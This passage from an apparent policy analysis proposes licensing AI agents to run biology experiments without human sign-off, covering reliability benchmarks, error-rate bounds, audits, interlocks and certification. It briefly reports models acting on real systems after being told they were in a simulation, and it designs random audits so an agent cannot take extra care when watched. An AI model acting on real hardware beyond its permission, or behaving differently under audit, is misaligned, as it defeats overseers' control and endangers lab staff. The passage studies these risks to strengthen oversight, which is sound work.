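Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on office tasks. One benchmark, GAIA, had 165 tasks that required searching the web, working with files and reasoning in several steps. The other, τ-bench, had 26 airline customer-service tasks, such as changing a booking or issuing a refund. Each model tried each task five times.

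| Dimension | How they tested it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Repeated the same task | Low in all models |
| Robustness | Reworded requests, made tools fail and changed data formats | Most models coped with failing tools, but many were sensitive to rewording |
| Predictability | Asked the agent how confident it was | Confidence became more realistic, but agents did not steadily get better at spotting their own failures |
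| Safety | Had a language model look for broken rules and rate the harm | Recent models broke fewer rules |

Reliability improved slightly overall during those 24 months, with a moderate gain on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's more structured tasks may make consistent behaviour easier. If so, giving a laboratory agent a narrow scope might also make it more consistent, because its work would be more structured. However, two benchmarks are too few to establish the reason for the difference.

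The predictability results matter to laboratories that want the agent to ask for help when it is unsure. Suppose an agent says it is 90% confident in every plan, and 90% of its plans are right. Its confidence matches its overall success rate, but doesn't help a reviewer choose which plans to check. For that, the agent must also be less confident in its wrong plans than in its right ones. On GAIA, this ability did not noticeably improve, and it got worse in some of the newest models.

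Agents were also more consistent in the kinds of action they chose than in the order they did them. A customer may not care whether an agent checks the booking or the fare rules first, but in a laboratory, moving a plate to the open bench before heating it instead of afterwards would be a class 3 error.

On τ-bench, the rule agents broke most often was to charge or refund the correct amount. Calculating a payment is different from measuring a liquid, but this is another sign that an agent can understand a request and still get a number wrong. Agents' sensitivity to rewording should also worry laboratories, since two technicians could ask for the same experiment in different words and get different plans.

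Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues think this may be because larger models can solve a problem in more ways. A laboratory might therefore prefer a less capable agent for routine work if that agent does it the same way every time.

Besides lacking laboratory tasks, the study used only one software set-up for each benchmark, and the language model it used to judge safety can make mistakes. It also attempted each task only five times, which is far too few to reveal rare failures.

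### From the test to the laboratory

An agent's score can change a lot when only the test changes. Other researchers had found that 24 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks contained errors, such as wrong answers in the answer key. When Rabanser and colleagues removed these tasks, almost all the agents scored better on predictability and safety. On the faulty tasks, an agent could be marked as overconfident when it was confident and correct.

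A laboratory that builds its own trial could easily make similar mistakes. If the biosafety officer writes the wrong inactivation temperature in the answer key, the trial will fail good plans and pass dangerous ones. Two people could write the answers separately and investigate every disagreement before the agent sees the tasks.

Agents can score higher on a real robot than in simulation, as they did in *ABC-Bench*. Liu and colleagues think this was because models didn't always check their work thoroughly in the simulator, whereas in the laboratory a person kept running the program until the error messages stopped. The physical result therefore measures how well a model does with a person's help. The success rate would probably be lower if the model had to find and fix every mistake before the robot started.

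An agent may also mistake a real system for a test. In September 2026, Anthropic described cases in which models acted on real systems after being told they were in a simulation. This matters in laboratories because an agent may practise on a virtual copy of the same robots it later controls. In Google's system, for example, the agent has one tool for trying out commands and another for sending them to the hardware. The instruments themselves should reject any command that doesn't belong to a permitted run, because telling the agent which system is real isn't enough.

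### What the largest trial can support

The results of the trials look quite different with an upper confidence bound added:

| Trial | Type of work | Result | Highest failure rate still compatible with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Ginkgo | Physical runs | 2 plates with flawed designs in 480 | 1.3% |
| *ABC-Bench*, best models | Code | 10 perfect runs out of 10 | 26% |
| *ABC-Bench*, real robot | Physical runs | 3 successes out of 3 | 63% |
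| *Labference*, GPT system | Simulated robot | 8 successes out of 10 | 51% |

These bounds assume independent attempts and cover any failure that the researchers counted, most of which would only waste a run.

The 480 plates are the best starting point for estimating the rate of serious errors. Even if someone had checked every plate and found no serious errors, the upper bound on that rate would be about 1 in 160. That is about 6 times the example laboratory's limit with an ideal interlock (1 in 1,000), 37 times its limit if 5% of serious errors get past the interlock (1 in 6,000), and 620 times its limit without an interlock (1 in 100,000).

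Each plate should count as one run, because the recipes on it can fail together. The 78 recipes on each plate came from the same design, and a single unit error spoiled all of them. Counting each of the 36,000 recipes as a run would give a bound of about 1 in 12,000, which meets the limit of 1 in 6,000, but it would wrongly treat the recipes as independent.

Even 480 is too high a count if the agent has to stay the same throughout the trial, because the researchers gave GPT-5 access to the internet, a computer and data analysis software before the fourth round. Only 238 of the plates came after that change, and a clean record on those would give a bound of about 1 in 80. A bound of 1 in 1,000 would require 2,995 clean plates, which would take a little over two years at the pace of the last three rounds, which took two months.

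None of the physical trials reports a count of serious errors. OpenAI and Ginkgo counted flawed designs, Liu and colleagues counted successful DNA assemblies, and Delley and colleagues measured how accurately the robot handled dye. AutoDNA's long demonstration was a single run. Serious errors would also have been hard to commit with the materials used, because cell extract, harmless DNA and food colouring can't infect anyone. So there is no measured rate of serious errors for an agent working with pathogens. The largest trial could have supported the bound of 1 in 160 only if it had used dangerous materials and a check for serious errors had found none.

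## What should a licence to run without sign-off require?

The United States has no licence for AI agents that run experiments, and its main biosafety rules don't require a person to approve each run. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), no overarching federal law with enforceable penalties governs biosafety, except the programme for especially dangerous pathogens and toxins. A mixture of other laws, guidance and self-governance covers the rest.

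### What the rules cover now

At institutions that receive money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, the scientist in charge needs a biosafety committee's approval to start or modify certain research. The University of South Carolina's *Principal Investigator Responsibilities* sets out this requirement, which comes from the current NIH Guidelines. The Guidelines cover only work with recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA, so they don't apply to a project that heats ordinary *Salmonella*.

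The rules have started to change. Since June 2025, committees have had to publish their meeting minutes, according to the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025). In August 2026, NIH proposed replacing the Guidelines. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) contains the draft, which also covers ordinary pathogens. It would apply to all biomedical research with biohazards at any institution with NIH funding, whoever pays for the project. As of June, NIH (2026) planned to publish the final policy in the autumn. The policy would take effect six months after publication.

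Under the draft, a committee could approve a project for up to three years, which is 30,000 runs at the example laboratory. The committee would also have to review any change that might affect its original safety assessment before the laboratory made it. This suits scientists who revise a protocol a few times a year. An agent that writes a new protocol for every run might need 40 reviews a day or none, depending on how broadly the committee had described the project. The committee could avoid this problem by approving an operating scope instead of a protocol.

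The draft mentions AI only in its definition of novel organisms. Committees would have to assess the training and expertise of a project's staff, but the draft doesn't require them to assess software that plans the staff's experiments.

Two White House policies from 2026 come closer to addressing AI, but neither covers agents' errors. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued in July, bans federal funding for experiments that make pathogens more dangerous in specified ways. It covers plans to build such an organism from a computer design, but generally not purely computational research. It also creates a group to monitor developments in AI and biology. A second policy, issued in November, requires recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. The Congressional Research Service notes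 that the duty to comply falls on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on AI developers.

A company without federal funding is largely outside all of these policies, though they encourage it to follow similar procedures.

### What reformers propose

GovAI argues that AI will let more people attempt more ambitious biology, which could increase the total number of accidents. It is particularly concerned about a "grey zone" of hobbyists, new companies and poorly funded laboratories that mean no harm but lack biosafety expertise. Its agenda would make a biosafety certificate a condition of access to AI models with sufficiently dangerous biological capabilities, and would have insurers, funders and investors take biosafety standards into account.

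These measures could apply to private laboratories that funding rules don't cover. But a certificate can't control access to a model that anyone can download. It would also cover only the laboratory's precautions, not the agent's error rate, so a well-run laboratory could still buy an unreliable agent.

GovAI also wants physical containment standards for self-driving laboratories, including conditions that halt an experiment for review. Its proposed registry of incidents and near misses would build on existing reporting systems and use a common classification, so that laboratories could compare their reports.

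In the commentary on AutoDNA, James Zou calls for laboratories to screen experiments before running them. Turner, who quotes the commentary, adds that laboratories need access controls and records of who authorised the work, and that evaluators should test whether the screening correctly classifies risky experiments. Zou is concerned about misuse, but the same screening could prevent accidents. Ordinary software could check each plan against the licence and send any plan outside the licence's scope to a person.

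Rabanser and colleagues recommend that reliability requirements rise with an agent's autonomy, since an agent working alone has no reviewer to catch its mistakes. Organisations could therefore require minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent leaves its pilot stage. Rabanser and colleagues also warn that developers can improve such scores without fixing the underlying failures, and that a good score alone shouldn't justify deployment.

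### What the licence would say

The example laboratory's licence could cover heat inactivation of one *Salmonella* strain, in one type of plate, with a named buffer, heating block and robot, for up to 10,000 runs a year. It would also fully identify the agent, including its language model version, instructions, tools and any stored notes. A different model with the same product name would count as a different agent.

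The licence would state the error limit and the tests before anyone saw a result. The calculations here assume an interlock that stops 99% of serious errors, so the agent may make no more than one serious error per 1,000 runs.

Every run would have to leave evidence that software can check, as *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* also recommends. For *Salmonella*, the evidence would include barcode scans, plate weights and measured temperatures. The run would stop if a reading was missing, if a weight didn't match the plan, or if the agent asked for an unlisted material or tried to change a safeguard. The plate would then stay in the safety cabinet until a person had looked at it.

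The agent would earn its independence in stages:

| Stage | What people do | How the stage ends |
|---|---|---|
| Trial | Approve every run | 2,995 runs without a serious error, or 4,740 with at most one, as chosen beforehand |
| Provisional licence | Audit one run in four | 2,500 runs without a reason to suspend |
| Full licence | Audit one run in 20 | The project's approval expires, or the laboratory suspends the licence |
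| Suspension | Approve every run | Someone finds and removes the cause, and the agent passes any tests it needs |

The provisional stage is short because a clean trial justifies only a limited number of further runs.

Audits check for errors that the interlock can't detect, such as a wrong label. Software should choose which runs to audit at random after they finish, so that neither the agent nor the staff can take extra care with them. Similarly, under the July policy, an independent body may audit up to 25% of the declarations scientists make each year that their proposals don't involve dangerous research.

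If ten such errors happened in a year and auditors recognised 70% of those they saw, auditing one run in four would have an 85% chance of finding at least one. At ten minutes per audit, this would take about an hour and 40 minutes a day. Auditing one run in 20 would take 20 minutes a day but have a 30% chance. Audits therefore tend to catch common problems but often miss rare ones. They also keep reviewers in practice, which matters because suspending the licence would bring back nearly seven hours of reviewing a day. A laboratory that had given its reviewers other jobs would be reluctant to suspend it.

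### Errors that the interlock stops

An agent exactly at the limit would make about ten serious errors a year. The interlock would stop almost all of them, letting one through every ten years on average. A laboratory that counted only the errors that got through would learn very little, because even if the agent became five times worse, there would be a 61% chance that none got through in a year. The interlock would stop about 50 errors that year.

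These intercepted errors are the best early warning. If errors are independent and the laboratory expects ten a year, the chance of exactly *k* is:

10ᵏ × *e*⁻¹⁰ / *k*!

Adding up this formula for 18 or more errors gives a probability of about 1.4%. An agent that makes 18 serious errors in a year has therefore either been very unlucky or is over the limit. The laboratory can suspend the licence as soon as the eighteenth error occurs, rather than at the end of the year, with the same chance of a false alarm.

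But 17 errors would also suggest that the agent is over the limit, though less conclusively. The laboratory could add an earlier warning at 11:

| Agent's true error rate | Expected errors a year | Chance of 11 or more | Chance of 18 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the limit | 5 | 1.4% | Under 0.01% |
| At the limit | 10 | 42% | 1.4% |
| Twice the limit | 20 | 99% | 70% |
| Five times the limit | 50 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

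Eleven errors could trigger an investigation while the agent keeps working, and 18 could trigger an automatic suspension. A third rule could suspend the agent after seven errors in any quarter. This rule would have a 97% chance of catching an agent with an error rate five times the limit within its first three months. For an agent exactly at the limit, it would cause a false alarm about once every 18 years. False alarms are acceptable because suspension only means that people approve runs again.

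Stricter limits are harder to monitor. If the limit were 1 in 6,000, the laboratory would expect fewer than two serious errors a year. Suspending the agent at the sixth error would rarely cause a false alarm, but it would have only a 12% chance of catching, within a year, an agent whose error rate was twice the limit. The laboratory would also need to watch less serious errors, such as wrong volumes in harmless runs, because they are more common and may have the same causes.

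Any serious error that gets past the interlock should suspend the licence immediately, because it reveals a gap that an unknown number of other errors could get through. A single case doesn't prove that the agent has got worse, since an agent at the limit has about a 10% chance of such an error in a year.

The count may fall because the interlock has stopped working or because staff have found a way around it, so the laboratory should keep testing the interlock with deliberate mistakes.

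Using intercepted errors to suspend a licence also gives people a reason to hide them. Under NIH's draft, institutions could instead report near misses confidentially to a new national centre, and NIH wouldn't use the reports for enforcement unless someone became infected or material escaped into the environment. The two approaches can be combined if the interlock records intercepted errors in a log that neither the agent nor the laboratory's managers can edit. Staff would confidentially report near misses that no sensor records, such as a label that someone corrected just in time.

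The draft would require high-containment laboratories to report potential releases from equipment failures even when a backup worked. A laboratory at biosafety level 2 would have to report an exposure to NIH only if it required treatment specific to the organism, so the example laboratory could have 50 intercepted errors a year without reporting any to NIH. A licence should require the laboratory to report these errors to the certifier.

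### Changes that reopen the licence

The laboratory could approve some changes in advance, much as the FDA does for medical devices. Others would need new tests:

| Change | What the laboratory must do |
|---|---|
| Replacement heating block of the same model | Requalify the block |
| New buffer or type of plate | Repeat the hazard analysis and test the affected steps |
| New organism | Get the committee's approval and hold a new trial |
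| New language model or instructions | Hold a new trial, with partial credit for the old record |
| Changed interlock | Bring back sign-off until the interlock passes its tests |
| More than 10,000 runs a year | Recalculate the error limit |

A silent update to the language model is the hardest change to handle. The laboratory needs a way to detect such updates even if its contract forbids them. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating reliability tests over time because performance can also degrade unnoticed as tools and data change.

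To detect silent updates, the laboratory could send the agent the same 50 harmless requests every morning, without running the resulting plans. Plans vary even without an update, so the laboratory would first have to measure the normal variation. If two of the 50 plans usually differed from the standard ones, ten or more would differ by chance on only about one morning in 40,000. If ten did differ one morning, the laboratory would bring back sign-off and call the supplier. This test can detect a broad change in behaviour but would probably miss an update that affected only rare errors. Running a downloaded model on the laboratory's own computers would prevent silent updates altogether, although the laboratory might have to accept a weaker model.

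### Who should certify the agent?

The biosafety committee is an obvious candidate to grant the licence because it knows the building, the staff and the organisms. NIH's draft requires at least five members, including two from outside the institution to represent the community, and bars anyone with a financial interest in a project from reviewing it. But the institution still benefits from the work, and few committees have members who can evaluate a language model or a trial designed to detect rare errors.

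Under the draft rules, a committee could let a single member approve research with ordinary pathogens in *Salmonella*'s risk group (NIH, 2026). That may be reasonable for a familiar experiment, but the full committee should decide whether to drop human sign-off.

The supplier knows the agent best and has the most to gain from a favourable result. A government body would be more independent but could be too slow. The July policy gives its review body a target of 90 days to assess a proposal. If a supplier replaced its model every four months, a review that long would take up three quarters of the time each version was current.

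It would be better to divide the job between an independent tester and the local committee. The tester could certify each version of an agent for a type of work, using results from many laboratories, and the committee could then decide whether the agent is safe with local equipment and organisms. The November policy on synthetic DNA is a useful precedent. The National Institute of Standards and Technology develops the tests for suppliers, and laboratories with federal life sciences funding must buy from certified suppliers. A similar rule could restrict those laboratories to certified agents.

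### Who is liable?

Current rules hold the institution and the scientist in charge responsible. In its draft, NIH expects that scientist to supervise staff and correct their errors, but it is hard to do the same for an agent that starts 40 runs a day. The penalties mostly involve funding, and they don't compensate a technician who falls ill. Under the July policy, scientists and institutions that fail to recognise and report unexpectedly dangerous research can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

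The laboratory should normally be liable for an agent's accidents, because it decides what goes into the freezer and which safeguards to install. Rabanser and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which a tribunal in British Columbia held a company responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. A laboratory would have even less excuse to blame its software, because it chose to remove the person who checked it. The supplier should pay if it changed the model without notice or misreported its test results, because the laboratory couldn't have prevented either.

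Insurance may encourage less care than GovAI hopes. If a laboratory has one exposure per century, at £10,000 each, the expected cost is £100 a year, too little to pay for an inspector's visit. An outbreak could cost far more than any policy would cover, so the premium wouldn't reflect that risk. Insurers might still refuse to cover a laboratory without a licence, which would be a cheap and useful check.

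### Could strict rules make laboratories less safe?

*One Risk Architecture, Not One Giant Rulebook* (Lingenfelter, 2026) points out that work can move between universities, companies and countries with different oversight. If a licence were too burdensome, some scientists might take their experiments to a laboratory that doesn't need one.

A strict licence could cause more accidents than a lenient one if it pushed work into unlicensed laboratories. Suppose the strict licence would halve the accident rate in licensed laboratories, but unlicensed laboratories have 20 times as many accidents per run as strictly licensed ones. The strict licence would then cause more accidents overall if more than about 5% of the work moved to unlicensed laboratories. Nobody has measured either the difference in accident rates or how much work would move.

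Moving to a commercial laboratory that accepts experiments over the internet is harder than it sounds. *No there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology* quotes Tessa Alexanian as saying that getting started with one is more like having to "establish a client relationship" than opening an account and placing an order. These laboratories are also better suited to large numbers of similar experiments than to small, unusual ones. A company that builds its own laboratory doesn't face these obstacles.

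The best protection against this is to make the licence easy to get for harmless work. An agent that handles only brewer's yeast, in a laboratory that stores nothing more dangerous, could need just a short trial and a scope check. NIH's draft similarly extends oversight to more organisms while reducing review for low-risk research. For dangerous work, the rules should apply whoever pays for it, which would probably require a new law in the United States. According to the July policy, stopping all the research it bans, including privately funded work, needs further legislation.

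### Work that should not qualify

No licence should cover pathogens that could cause an outbreak or new organisms that nobody has classified. Under NIH's draft, a committee couldn't approve work with an unclassified organism until NIH had determined the containment level, so an agent certainly shouldn't choose that level by itself. It also shouldn't decide that a pathogen is now weak enough to handle in a less protected room.

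Experiments that modify pathogens or select among their variants also need a person's approval, because an agent that improves an organism's growth over many rounds could make a pathogen hardier without anyone intending it. The July policy requires federally funded scientists to stop immediately if their research may have become dangerous in this way, and to notify the funding agency within 24 hours. But an agent working through a weekend could complete several more rounds before anyone read the results.

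Other work could qualify once it meets aviation's single-failure rule, with an independent safeguard against every mistake by the agent that could infect someone.

If a licence permanently excludes work with the most dangerous organisms, people can still approve the plan from an office and leave the handling to a robot, so the exclusion needn't put anyone back in the room with the organisms.
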